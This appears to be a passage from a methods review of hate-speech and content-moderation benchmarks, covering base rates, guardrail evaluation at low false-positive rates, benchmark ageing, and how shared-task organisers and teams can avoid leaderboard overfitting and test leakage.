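Such samples are rare because annotators have to read many harmless posts to find each hateful one. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They drew 20,000 at random in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 from each of India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators labelled each sampled tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the final label.

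On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share was 0.2% in Kenya and 1.7% in India, although the paper's count of 430 hateful Indian tweets would make India's share 2.2%.

The paper measures detection by average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short constructed test sentences.

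Part of the fall from 40% to 9.4% again comes from the base rate, because average precision drops when harmful posts become rarer, even if a model separates them from harmless posts equally well. Random scores would get an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, so 9.4% is still about 13 times better than chance. The figure correctly reflects the many false alarms, but it doesn't show that the models are four times worse at recognising real hate speech.

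Separate evidence suggests that the content of the tweets also affected performance. Of the 50 highest-scoring tweets, 32% were merely offensive, meaning that they insulted people without attacking a protected characteristic. Political groups were the target of up to 66% of hate speech (in German), but academic datasets cover them much less. Across the twelve samples, performance correlated with how closely the targets in academic datasets matched those in the tweets (0.76), but not clearly with the amount of labelled data.

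A leaderboard's main product is an order, and the order also changed. This table gives the average precision, in percent, of the best open-source model for each language and of Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector:

| Language | Open-source, academic data | Perspective, academic data | Open-source, random tweets | Perspective, random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | **25.8** | 18.7 | 5.8 | **10.2** |
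| English | 38.2 | **58.9** | 9.0 | **10.1** |
| French | 35.7 | **40.1** | 16.0 | **37.7** |
| German | **64.3** | 53.6 | **19.3** | 18.8 |
| Indonesian | **90.2** | 65.5 | 3.5 | **11.1** |
| Portuguese | 18.7 | **30.9** | 3.1 | **14.5** |
| Spanish | **54.9** | 50.9 | 11.6 | **34.1** |
| Turkish | **32.1** | 31.4 | 1.9 | **6.5** |

In four of the eight languages, the open-source model led on academic data and Perspective led on random tweets. The base rate alone can't easily explain this reversal, because it was the same for both systems. The Indonesian model's fall from 90.2% to 3.5% suggests that it had trained on some of the same academic data. These comparisons are imprecise, though. The Indonesian sample has only about 60 hateful tweets, and the German systems are nearly tied on random tweets.

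### Random posts on Bluesky

The models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested current ones on posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes both its posts and its moderation labels. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, includes 1,000 posts drawn uniformly from the whole stream and 1,000 that Bluesky had already moderated. Human annotators judged 2.7% of the random posts and 83.7% of the moderated posts unsafe. The models read Bluesky's policy before judging each post:

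| System | F1, moderated posts | F1, random posts | Unsafe random posts found | False alarms on random posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 16 of 24 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 16 of 24 | 22 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 15 of 24 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 14 of 24 | 31 |
| Bluesky's own system | 0.91 | 0.22 | 3 of 24 | 0 |

The last two columns are derived from the published precision and recall. Those values are consistent with 24 unsafe posts, not the 27 implied by a share of 2.7%.

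On the moderated posts, the four models are tied, and their score means very little. Bluesky's system had flagged all of these posts by definition, which was enough for an F1 of 0.91. On the random posts, the models differ clearly, mainly in how many false alarms they raise. GPT-5.6 raised 31 and Gemini 13, which is unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference between finding 14 and 16 unsafe posts could easily be due to chance.

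Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta built to screen prompts and chatbot answers, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, against 0.44 for the general model from which Meta developed it. Giving it the Bluesky policy raised its F1 only to 0.24.

### What do the mistakes cost?

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out that platforms can allow a post, flag it, remove it or send it to a human reviewer, and that they rarely remove a post based on its label alone. Some errors are more serious than others, and the number of reviewers is limited. F1 doesn't account for any of these factors.

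A simple improvement is to report the two error rates separately. *Beyond Hate* (2026) compares the share of hateful content that a model misses with the share of harmless content that it flags, and calls the model under-moderating if the first is larger. By this measure, Khelili and Abdeli's system under-moderates, because it misses 29.7% of hateful memes and flags 16.8% of harmless ones. But if only 1% of memes were hateful, then out of every 10,000 memes it would miss 30 hateful ones and wrongly flag 1,659 harmless ones. Most people would say it over-moderates, unless they thought a miss was far worse than a false alarm.

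A hypothetical rival in A1 that misses 63 hateful memes and raises only 20 false alarms would have a macro-F1 of 0.780 and rank above the real system, which scored 0.760. If a miss is k times as harmful as a false alarm, the total harm from errors on the test set is 44k + 59 for the real system and 63k + 20 for the rival, so the lower-ranked system is the better choice when k is above about 2. If only 1% of memes were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, k would have to be above about 85. A platform might accept such a ratio for death threats, but probably not for rude jokes.

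Costs also determine the right threshold. With calibrated scores, a platform minimises its total cost by flagging every post whose probability of being harmful exceeds 1/(1 + k), where k is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. That threshold is 0.33 when k is 2 and about 0.01 when k is 85. A threshold that a team tuned for macro-F1 would minimise a platform's cost only by coincidence.

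If human reviewers make the final decision, their time is the main constraint, and a classifier is useful if it puts harmful posts near the top of the queue. On the HateDay tweets, reviewing the top 1% would catch 20% to 40% of hate speech in most languages and countries. Catching more than 80% would mean reviewing at least 10%, or 5.1 million English tweets a day. *NaijaHate* (2024) found similar diminishing returns on Nigerian Twitter, where reviewing 1% of tweets caught 60% of hate speech and reviewing 10% caught only 76%.

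Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) found more promising results for this use in a larger study of the same day on Twitter, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They had annotators label 540,000 tweets according to Twitter's own policy, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the highest-scoring 3.2%.

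They then simulated reviewers who read tweets in order of predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the staff numbers Twitter had reported, review would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate speech, using engagement as a proxy for exposure. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost roughly 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The same classifiers would be unfit to remove posts automatically. If a shared task scores only labels, its scores can't show which of these two uses a classifier suits.

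### Classifiers that screen prompts

The consequences of errors are just as uneven for guardrails, classifiers that check what people ask a language model or what it answers. Most users ask for nothing harmful, and a guardrail that blocks 10% of their requests would drive many of them away. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for judging guardrails at a false-positive rate of 1% or less.

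A language model trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict found 76.9% of unsafe texts on average at its default threshold, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With a threshold strict enough to allow only 1% false positives, its recall fell to 13.8%. Without the reasoning step, recall at the same false positive rate was 40.0%, even though reasoning improved overall accuracy. Reasoning had pushed nearly all scores close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones, so a stricter threshold could no longer separate confident errors from correct verdicts.

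Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found an even wider gap between two guardrails that would rank close together on an ordinary leaderboard. LeanGuard, a small classifier that gives only a label, had an average F1 of 82.90, and GuardReasoner-1B, which reasons before giving a label, had 82.05. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard detected 44.8% of harmful texts and GuardReasoner-1B detected 10.1%. If 1% of texts were harmful, 31% of LeanGuard's flags would be correct, compared with 9% of GuardReasoner-1B's. This supports the result of Chegini and colleagues, but it isn't fully independent evidence because both papers used the same training data.

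Na also doubts that current benchmarks are hard enough. The same language model averaged an F1 of 81.35 when Na trained it with reasoning and 81.42 without. Either reasoning doesn't help with this kind of decision, or the benchmarks contain too few cases that need it. Some of the 13 test sets are too easy. On SimpleSafetyTests, for example, four guardrails all scored at least 99. ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations with a chatbot, is harder, and GuardReasoner-1B scored 73.9 on it. The benchmarks as a whole aren't saturated, since an average of 83 leaves many errors, but those errors may come from disputed labels or missing context, which more reasoning would not fix.

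Testing guardrails on familiar prompts may also overstate their accuracy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on prompts from public datasets and on 145 new prompts. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts.

### What an average hides

A functional test uses short, clear-cut sentences to check one ability of a classifier, such as telling a slur from a post that quotes the slur to condemn it. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) has 22 such tests each for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Translators adapted sentence templates from HateCheck, and Ng and colleagues filled them with the names of groups that local experts identified. They kept a sentence only if three native speakers agreed on its label and found it natural.

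The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 between 80 and 89 in the four languages. Most models did very well on direct threats, slurs and hateful profanity. They did worst on counter-speech, which quotes or mentions hate in order to reject it, and also had trouble with negated hateful statements. Counter-speech tests make up only about 5% of the template-generated sentences, so a model could fail all of them and still get about 95% right. A platform that used such a model to remove posts would silence people who object to hate speech.

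Fine-tuning the models on older hate speech data made this harder to see from the average. It raised the F1 of Google's Gemma in all four languages, for example from 83.1 to 88.7 in Vietnamese. Counter-speech results also improved but often stayed below chance for several model families. In Indonesian, fine-tuning made some models worse at recognising implied insults and hate that spans more than one clause.

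Ng and colleagues had a language model write a second, more colloquial set of sentences, on which the fine-tuned models handled counter-speech much better. This set deserves less trust because only 72% of a sample of 400 sentences met all the quality criteria, and many didn't test the intended ability. The results also showed another gap that an average would hide. Before fine-tuning, F1 was between 0.70 and 0.78 for hate about religion or ethnicity, but often below 0.60 for hate about disability and HIV.

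Functional tests are better at finding a model's weaknesses than at showing that it works well. The models that averaged 87.2% on HateCheck scored 9.4% on HateDay, a random day of tweets. But the weakness HateCheck found with quoted hate is real, because quoted hate also appeared among the false alarms in HateDay.

### Do benchmarks age?

The word "gammon", which means ham, has also become a political insult in Britain. A test set from before that change can't show whether a classifier detects the insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022, and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings on four fixed hate speech benchmarks.

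Most models were worse at detecting hateful posts from later years but better at recognising harmless ones. GPT-4o's F1 on the hateful class fell from 0.76 for posts from 2017 to 0.60 for posts from 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older word associations and miss new ones.

Most of this fall comes from a drop in the share of hateful posts, from about 50% in 2017 to about 30% in 2022. These shares follow from the harmless-class F1 of one small model, which seems to have labelled every post harmless. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 error rates, its F1 on the hateful class would still have fallen to about 0.64. Only the remaining four points could come from changes in language or in the kind of posts.

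The second experiment better isolates the effect of new words. It used 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, the second of which contained a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling". Six of the 20 models gave the two sentences different verdicts in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Swapping one familiar synonym for another can also change a model's verdict, so the new words may not have caused every change.

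Model rankings on the fixed benchmarks correlated at between −0.28 and −0.15 with the ranking on the yearly posts, and at between −0.31 and 0.19 with the ranking on new words. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks are unreliable predictors over time. But with only 20 models, all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, and their upper ends range from 0.08 to 0.53. The data don't show that good benchmark scores predict robustness to change, but most of the comparisons can't rule out a weak positive relationship.

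### Where the rankings hold up

The four fixed benchmarks correlated somewhat more strongly with one another, at 0.36 on average. This is weak support for leaderboards, because a single correlation of that size among 20 models would also have an interval that just includes zero.

Large differences between systems are more likely to hold on a different test. On ModerationBench, Gemini 3.5 came first or tied for first on the random posts, the moderated posts and a third set of posts that resembled moderated ones. Llama Guard did worse on all three than the general-purpose model it was built from. In HateDay, Perspective's clear lead in French and Portuguese also carried over from academic data to random tweets. A platform can therefore use a ranking to discard poor candidates, even if it can't use one to choose reliably between the top two.

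Shared tasks also produce resources that remain useful whoever wins, such as POLAR's labelled texts in several languages for which little data existed. Labelled data can improve detection considerably, but it has to suit the task. In experiments by Ng and colleagues, fine-tuning on existing collections raised Gemma's F1 from 74.5 to 86.2 in Singlish but lowered it from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin. HateDay found that coverage of the right targets mattered more than the amount of data, which gives organisers a reason to choose their posts carefully.

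The system papers can be as valuable as the data. Khelili and Abdeli released their code and the confusion matrix, which is needed to calculate how their system might do at a lower base rate. They also reported a failed idea. They had expected a mismatch between a meme's picture and its caption to be a sign of hate, but the average similarity was 0.236 for hateful memes and 0.238 for harmless ones. The version of their system using this signal scored 0.688 on the development set, against 0.734 for the simpler one. Each score came from a single training run, but the similarity figures don't depend on that run, and the next team can use them to avoid trying the same thing.

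## What can organisers do?

Most ways to climb a leaderboard depend on choices that organisers make before teams register. Organisers rarely run the same task twice under different rules, so arguments for a particular rule usually rely on arithmetic, a simulation or a problem in one competition.

### How large should the development set be?

A development set or public split should be large enough to show the differences that teams are looking for. Suppose that exactly one of two systems is right on a share d of the posts, and that their true accuracies differ by Δ. For an 80% chance that the difference comes out statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the set needs about

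n = 7.85 × d / Δ²

posts. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². A measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the true difference must be another 0.84 larger for four samples in five to pass that mark. Organisers can estimate d by comparing two baseline systems.

If d is 10% and the organisers want teams to be able to recognise an improvement of three points, they need 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 870 posts. Other differences need these numbers:

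| Difference in accuracy | Posts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 |
| 2 points | 1,960 |
| 3 points | 870 |
| 5 points | 310 |
| 7 points | 160 |

POLAR's 160 English development texts could reliably show a difference of seven points, but the winner beat the organisers' baseline by only 5.2 points of macro-F1.

The posts for a larger development set have to come from the test set or the training set. POLAR had 1,612 labelled English texts outside the training set. Putting 870 of them in the development set would shrink the test set to about 740 and raise the smallest score difference it could reliably show from 2.3 to 3.3 points. Taking the extra texts from the training set instead would reduce teams' training data by 22%. Organisers can make up most of this loss by releasing the development labels when the test phase begins, as ArGuard did with its dev-test memes. *SemEval-2025 Task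 9* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement for a competition on food hazards.

The 116 development texts in the emotion task and the 504 segments in ChildSafeAds were too few to separate the leading systems. But no practical test set is large enough for the rarest labels. Only 17 of ArGuard's 5,000 memes have the label "exclusion", so a test set would need about 8,800 memes to include 30 examples of it. Merging such a label with another or reporting it outside the average takes less work.

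### Where should the test posts come from?

If organisers want the test set to resemble the training data, they can split one pool at random, but they should keep related posts together. ChildSafeAds kept each YouTube channel in a single split, but not each advertiser. Bertaglia and colleagues cite a participant's count that 70.4% of the test segments came from advertisers in the labelled data. Copying each advertiser's most common training label scored 0.465 on the development set, while always guessing the most common label scored 0.082 on the test set. Bertaglia and colleagues suggest holding out advertisers too, or reporting separate scores for familiar and new ones.

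Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), a paper from a competition on turning messy social media posts into clear claims, describes a test post about Mike Pence changing his Twitter banner. The training and development data already contained almost the same claim, so a system could copy the known answer. The paper finds such overlaps by turning every post into a vector and measuring the similarity between vectors. Organisers can do this with little effort before they release anything. The example shows that the overlap existed, but not that it changed the ranking.

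If the test set will differ from the training data, organisers should announce what changes: the class shares, the source, the period or the label definitions. Teams can then choose a threshold or collect suitable data in advance instead of inferring the change from the unlabelled test set. Organisers should update the announcement if the plan changes. ArGuard's early page listed an unsafe share of 86%, but the share in the final test set was 49%. Teams may tune to exact shares, so announcing a range may be better. No competition described here tested whether announcing changes leads to a fairer ranking.

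### Separate tracks for familiar and unfamiliar posts

Organisers who want to test both situations can rank them separately. Lai, Celli and colleagues (2023), in *HaSpeeDe3 at EVALITA 2023*, did this for hate speech in Italian tweets. Teams received 5,600 labelled tweets about politics. In the in-domain track, they classified 1,400 more political tweets. The cross-domain track used those tweets and another 3,000 about religion, for which teams had no development data. These are the macro-F1 scores of each team's better run in the cross-domain track, for the five teams with results on both topics:

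| Team | Politics | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| odang4 | **0.913** | 0.521 |
| extremITA | 0.908 | **0.653** |
| LMU | 0.901 | 0.646 |
| BERTicelli | 0.898 | 0.540 |
| INGEOTEC | 0.885 | 0.552 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.846 | 0.572 |

The system that scored best on politics scored worst on religion, below a simple word-count baseline. A single test set of political tweets would not have shown this.

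The mean score over all runs fell from 0.889 to 0.574. Part of this fall is due to prior shift, since half of the political test tweets were hateful but only 16% of the religious ones were. If a system with a macro-F1 of 0.889 makes both kinds of error equally often, the change in class shares alone would lower its score to about 0.83. Most of the fall must therefore come from the tweets or how annotators labelled them. This is good evidence that a second track can reveal something new, although five teams are too few to show how often rankings reverse. To add a second track, organisers need another labelled dataset.

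Where a new dataset is too expensive, organisers can make a harder test set from posts they already have. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, do it in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model to detect hate speech in the dataset.
2. Take the model's hidden representation of each post, a list of numbers that the model computes just before it chooses a label.
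3. Group posts with similar representations into clusters.
4. Put whole clusters into the test set until it holds 10% of the posts, while keeping the class shares equal in training and test.

In the harder of the two ways to split the data by cluster, the test clusters lie close together and far from the rest, so a model trained on the remaining posts has seen little like them. On Reddit posts, four models had an F1 of about 82% on the hateful class after a random split, but most scores were between 0 and 25% after the harder split. On a second dataset, from Twitter and Gab, performance fell to the level of random guessing or below.

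On a separate random sample of the Twitter and Gab posts, the same models did about as well as models trained on a normal split, so the training data was still useful. A split made with one model was also hard for the other three, though slightly harder for the model used to make it. Organisers who use this method would therefore put teams that build on that model at a small disadvantage.

There is strong evidence that these splits are hard for the older, related models in the study, but none that a system's rank on them predicts its rank on a platform. Züfle and colleagues also warn that the splits probably underestimate real performance. A hard split is therefore more suitable as a second score alongside a random test set than as the basis for the official ranking.

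### Which external data may teams use?

The rule on external data determines whether a competition compares methods or collections of data. In HaSpeeDe 3, teams could train only on the data provided in the in-domain track, but could use any data in the cross-domain track. The two best systems on religious tweets had trained on other Italian datasets, but odang4 came last despite adding a dataset on Islamophobia.

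Organisers should check whether the training data they allow shares a source with the test set. ArGuard's organisers allowed training on AraSafe and also took test prompts from it. Khairallah and Zubiaga's score depended on that overlap even after they had removed exact copies. The organisers could have excluded AraSafe from training, taken the new test prompts from an unpublished source, or published a separate score for each source. Publishing separate scores would have taken little extra work and shown readers how much of the winning score came from AraSafe.

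Existing corpora are a risk even without such a rule. *StanceNakba Shared Task* (Aldous, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on political stance whose Arabic posts all came from a corpus presented in 2024. Any team that has that corpus also has the test labels. Organisers can forbid its use by name, but the ban's value depends on whether teams obey it, and organisers can't easily check whether a pretrained model was trained on the corpus. New annotation is the safest remedy but also the most expensive. ArGuard is strong evidence that overlap can change scores enormously, but it is a single case.

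### Submissions and displayed scores

A submission limit restricts how much a team can learn about the hidden labels. The food hazard task allowed five submissions a day and 100 in total during development, compared with POLAR's 999. On 160 texts, a limit of 100 would reduce the expected accuracy of the boosting attack from 98% to about 73%. The same limit would have much less effect on ordinary selection. For equally good, independent variants, the upward bias of the best score would fall only from 10.2 to 7.9 points.

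Submission limits seem unlikely to hinder most honest teams. POLAR's participants averaged eleven development submissions in Subtask 1, so a limit of 100 would probably have affected few of them. Limits may be hard to enforce, because they apply to accounts and one person could open several. Theory and simulations support strict limits on small public sets. The Kaggle results suggest that limits matter less on large ones, since even contests with thousands of submissions showed little overfitting.

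Organisers can also show less precise scores. On 160 texts, one more correct prediction raises accuracy by 0.6 points. Rounding to whole points would still reveal more than half of such changes, while rounding to the nearest three points, about one standard error, would hide roughly four in five. Coarse scores should discourage honest teams from chasing noise, though no experiment here tests this, but they also hide real improvements of one or two points. Rounding is a weak defence against a deliberate attack, and the Ladder, which reports only clear improvements, protects the labels better.

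Rounding may not protect information about the classes either. In ChildSafeAds, teams could work out from the majority-class baseline's score, 0.1274, that all five types of offer occurred in the test set. If the score had been rounded to 0.13, they could have calculated only that physical goods made up 45% to 51% of the segments if there were five types, or 33% to 37% if there were four. But physical goods made up 48% of the training data, which fits the first range, so teams could still have guessed correctly that there were five. To prevent this, the organisers would have had to withhold the score until the task ended.

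Organisers should show no scores during the test phase. The ChildSafeAds team "runner" chose between two variants by uploading one of them to the test leaderboard. According to Bertaglia and colleagues, its entry scored 0.702, and the system it would have submitted without this check scored 0.680. The team disclosed this and would have come fourth either way, but the 2.2-point gain from one upload is direct evidence that an open leaderboard can raise the official score.

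A drawback of a closed leaderboard is that a team can't see that it has uploaded a broken file, such as the misordered predictions in the toxic spans task. Organisers can prevent most such accidents by requiring an item number beside every prediction and telling teams whether their file's format is valid. Alam and colleagues gave ArGuard's teams a format checker for this purpose.

If teams may submit more than once in the test phase, the last submission should count, not the best. Suppose that a POLAR team submits five equally good variants with an accuracy of 80%, and that any two of them are both right or both wrong on 90% of the 1,452 English test texts. By the selection formula, the best of the five would score about 0.7 points too high, slightly more than the winner's lead of 0.6. If the last one counts, the team has to commit to a system without knowing which was lucky. A team might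 upload the wrong file last, so organisers could instead let each team mark its official entry. They could also follow HaSpeeDe 3, which allowed two runs per subtask and published both scores. The case for counting the last submission rests on arithmetic, as none of these tasks compared the two rules.

### Ranking with ties

Even with all these protections, a ranking can separate systems whose scores differ only by noise. In the Arabic part of StanceNakba, second and third place were 0.0006 apart in macro-F1 on 181 test posts, where a single post changes accuracy by 0.0055. ArGuard gave equal ranks to systems with the same score to three decimals, so two teams with 0.984 shared first place in B1, while a team with 0.790 ranked above one with 0.788 in B2. Ties under this rule depend on rounding and don't take the size of the test set into account.

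Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, used a significance test instead. Their shared task asked systems to predict how annotators would disagree about sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference. The organisers ranked the systems on each dataset as follows:

1. Sort the systems by score. The best one starts the first cluster.
2. Compare the next system with the leader of the cluster, item by item, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the items by how much the two systems' errors differ, and checks whether the larger differences tend to favour one system.
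3. If the difference is not significant at the 5% level, the system joins the cluster and shares its rank.
4. If it is significant, the system starts a new cluster, and later systems face this new leader.

The overall ranking averaged the ranks from the four datasets. For predicting the distribution of annotators' answers, the top three teams had these ranks:

| Team | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference | Mean rank with ties | Mean rank without ties |
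|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| DeMeVa | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| twinhter | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows that the ties decided second place. Without them, twinhter would have finished ahead of DeMeVa.

Systems that share a rank may not be equally good. On the small paraphrase dataset, a system tied with the leader despite an error 22% larger, while on the much larger irony dataset, an error 4% larger put a system in the next cluster. The boundaries between clusters can also be arbitrary. On the inference data, a system with an error of 0.449 shared third place with one at 0.356, while one at 0.469 came sixth. The procedure compares systems only with the leader of a cluster, so it never tested whether 0.449 and 0.469 differed significantly.

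A moderation task ranked by macro-F1 needs a different test, because a single post has no macro-F1. Organisers can take two systems, swap their labels on a random half of the posts, recalculate the difference in macro-F1, and repeat this thousands of times. If random swaps often produce a difference as large as the real one, the systems count as tied. By the earlier estimate of the standard error, POLAR's top two English teams would probably have shared first place. Statistical theory supports such ties well. They might also make teams care less about tiny gains, but that is a guess, and organisers may find it harder to advertise a competition without a single winner.

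### Showing how much the threshold contributed

A leaderboard could show two more numbers beside the official score: the same metric at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and a score that needs no threshold, such as AUC. Teams would have to upload the model's score for each post as well as the label. Take the model from the ten-post example, which two teams use with different thresholds, and a hypothetical third team with a better model:

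| Team | Official macro-F1 | Macro-F1 at 0.5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, tuned threshold | 0.800 | 0.670 | 0.83 |
| First model, threshold of 0.5 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.83 |
| Better model, threshold of 0.5 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.92 |

The tuned system ranks first in the official column, but the other two columns show that its whole lead comes from the threshold. Only the AUC shows that the third team's model is better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. Organisers could also check whether any single threshold reproduces a team's labels. If none does, the team used another rule, such as a quota per language or manual corrections.

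The score at a threshold of 0.5 can mislead when a model's scores are not calibrated, as with the POLAR teams that weighted rare labels heavily in training. Organisers could handle this by choosing each system's threshold themselves, using the same search on the development set. Some systems, such as a language model that only answers "hateful" or "not hateful", may have no useful scores to upload. For screening prompts, recall at a false-positive rate of 1% would be more useful to a platform than AUC. LeanGuard and GuardReasoner-1B had almost equal F1 scores but very different recall at that rate, which is evidence that the official score can hide large differences. The proposal to publish extra columns otherwise rests on argument, though it would be easy to test.

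### Asking for programs instead of labels

Organisers who collect label files can't see how a team produced them. If teams submit programs and the organisers run them without a network connection, nobody can read the test posts, look up their labels or correct answers by hand. In ChildSafeAds, this would have ruled out the three hand-set labels that lifted one team from sixth to second place.

Requiring teams to submit programs instead of predictions would not rule out quotas or other batch rules, because a program that receives the whole test file can still apply them. To prevent this, the organisers have to give the program one post at a time and clear its memory after each one, because a program that retains information from earlier posts can keep a running quota. They can also run it on the full test set and then on a random half. If the program gives the same answers when rerun on identical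 input, but a post's label changes between the full set and the half, the label depended on the other posts.

A small task need not take much computing time. Bertaglia and colleagues report that the Nürnberg team's nine-model ensembles labelled the ChildSafeAds test set in under three hours on one graphics processor, and another team's system took 25.5 minutes. At three hours each, all 21 entries would have taken 63 hours, though processing posts one at a time is slower. The ban on network access may be a bigger problem. In ArGuard, the team NYUAD came fifth in A1 and sixth in B1 with a system built on embeddings (numerical representations of posts) from commercial models, including Google's and OpenAI's. The team could not have packed those models into a program.

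An easier compromise is to require teams to publish their code, as the food hazard task did. Other researchers can then look for batch rules and try to reproduce the result, but they can't be sure that the published code produced the submitted labels. The argument for running teams' code is mostly logical, since a program can't use other posts if it has no access to them. Kaggle's move from uploaded predictions to code shows that large competitions can work this way, but not how much the change improved the rankings.

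## What can participants do?

A team can't change the size of the development set or the source of the test posts, but it does decide which labelled posts influence which choices. This order keeps the choices apart:

1. Run the organisers' scoring script locally and test it on small invented files. A file with one stray label for a class without true examples, for instance, would show which account of the ChildSafeAds script is right.
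2. Set aside some labelled posts that no tuning touches, keeping posts by the same author or channel together.
3. Choose models, settings and thresholds by cross-validation on the remaining posts.
4. Upload to the public leaderboard only to check that the file works and that the score is roughly what cross-validation predicted. On a set as small as POLAR's, a gap of a few points is no reason to change anything.
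5. Write down the complete label rule, including thresholds and tie-breaks, before the test posts arrive. Then score the system once on the posts set aside. If the result leads to more tuning, those posts no longer count as untouched.
6. Submit that system with that rule.

A rule fixed at step 5 can't depend on the test set as a whole, so it would also work on a single new post. Even a sensible final check on the test data can mislead. In GermEval, the German competition on harmful tweets, Steigerwald and colleagues discarded any candidate that gave the majority label to a much smaller share of test tweets than that label had in the training data. This check catches systems that flag too much, but only if the class shares stay the same between the training and test data. In ArGuard's B1, where the shares changed sharply, it would have rejected the winning system.

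### Nested validation, step by step

If a team picks the threshold with the best F1 on held-back posts, as in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, the F1 on those posts is too high because of the selection effect. Ordinary cross-validation has the same problem when the team tunes and scores on the same folds. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), which presents software for scientific data, gives the condition for an honest estimate: every decision must use only the training part of each fold. Nested validation meets this condition by choosing thresholds on inner folds and scoring them on outer ones. With five folds, it works like this:

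1. Put fold 1 aside as the outer fold.
2. Use folds 2 to 5 as inner folds. Train on three of them, score the posts in the fourth, and repeat until every post in the four folds has a score from a model that did not train on it.
3. Choose the thresholds that give the highest macro-F1 on these scores.
4. Train a model on all of folds 2 to 5, score fold 1, and apply the chosen thresholds without changing them.
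5. Repeat with each of the other folds as the outer fold. Then pool the predicted labels from all five and calculate macro-F1 once.

Pooling predictions across folds helps with rare classes, since a single fold may contain no examples of them. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) does this for some of its systems. Its folds contain 29 to 32 users each, and no user appears in more than one.

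The procedure produces five sets of thresholds, and its score measures the method of choosing them, not any one set. To get the final system, the team applies the same tuning method to all the labelled data, as *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) describes. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), Varma and Simon found the nested estimate "almost unbiased". The procedure is most useful when a team has too little data to set any aside at step 2 of the protocol.

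The drawback of the five steps above is computing time, since they require training 25 models instead of five. If the team also compares 20 training settings, the inner folds alone require 5 × 4 × 20 = 400 models. Trying more thresholds takes almost no extra computing time, because the scores stay the same. As a shortcut, the team can train only the five models of ordinary cross-validation, choose thresholds on the scores from four folds, and apply them to the fifth. This leaks a little information, because the models that scored the four folds had trained on the fifth.

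A team that only wants to pick a model may not need nested cross-validation. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared 12 learning algorithms on 115 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation usually selected an algorithm about as good as the one nested cross-validation selected, even though its scores were biased. They limit this conclusion to algorithms with few settings to tune, so it may not apply to a system with ten thresholds.

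### What nesting revealed in TTLab's system

AlexandriaX-2026 was a translation competition, but one of its subtasks also involved turning scores into labels. Systems had to mark and classify errors in machine translations from English into five Arabic dialects. *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (Abusaleh, Verma and Mehler, 2026) describes the system that came third. The system flags a piece of text as an error if its score exceeds a threshold set separately for each dialect. The training set has only 1,125 sentences, with between 169 and 263 per dialect.

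The team first tuned and scored the thresholds on the same five folds, then used the shortcut described above. It did this for three versions of the system, which differed in the training loss and in whether the three rarest error categories were merged:

| Version | Same folds | Nested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss, merged categories (submitted) | 39.4 | 35.4 | 4.0 |
| Cross-entropy loss, merged categories | 39.1 | 34.6 | 4.5 |
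| Focal loss, separate categories | 39.3 | 35.9 | 3.4 |

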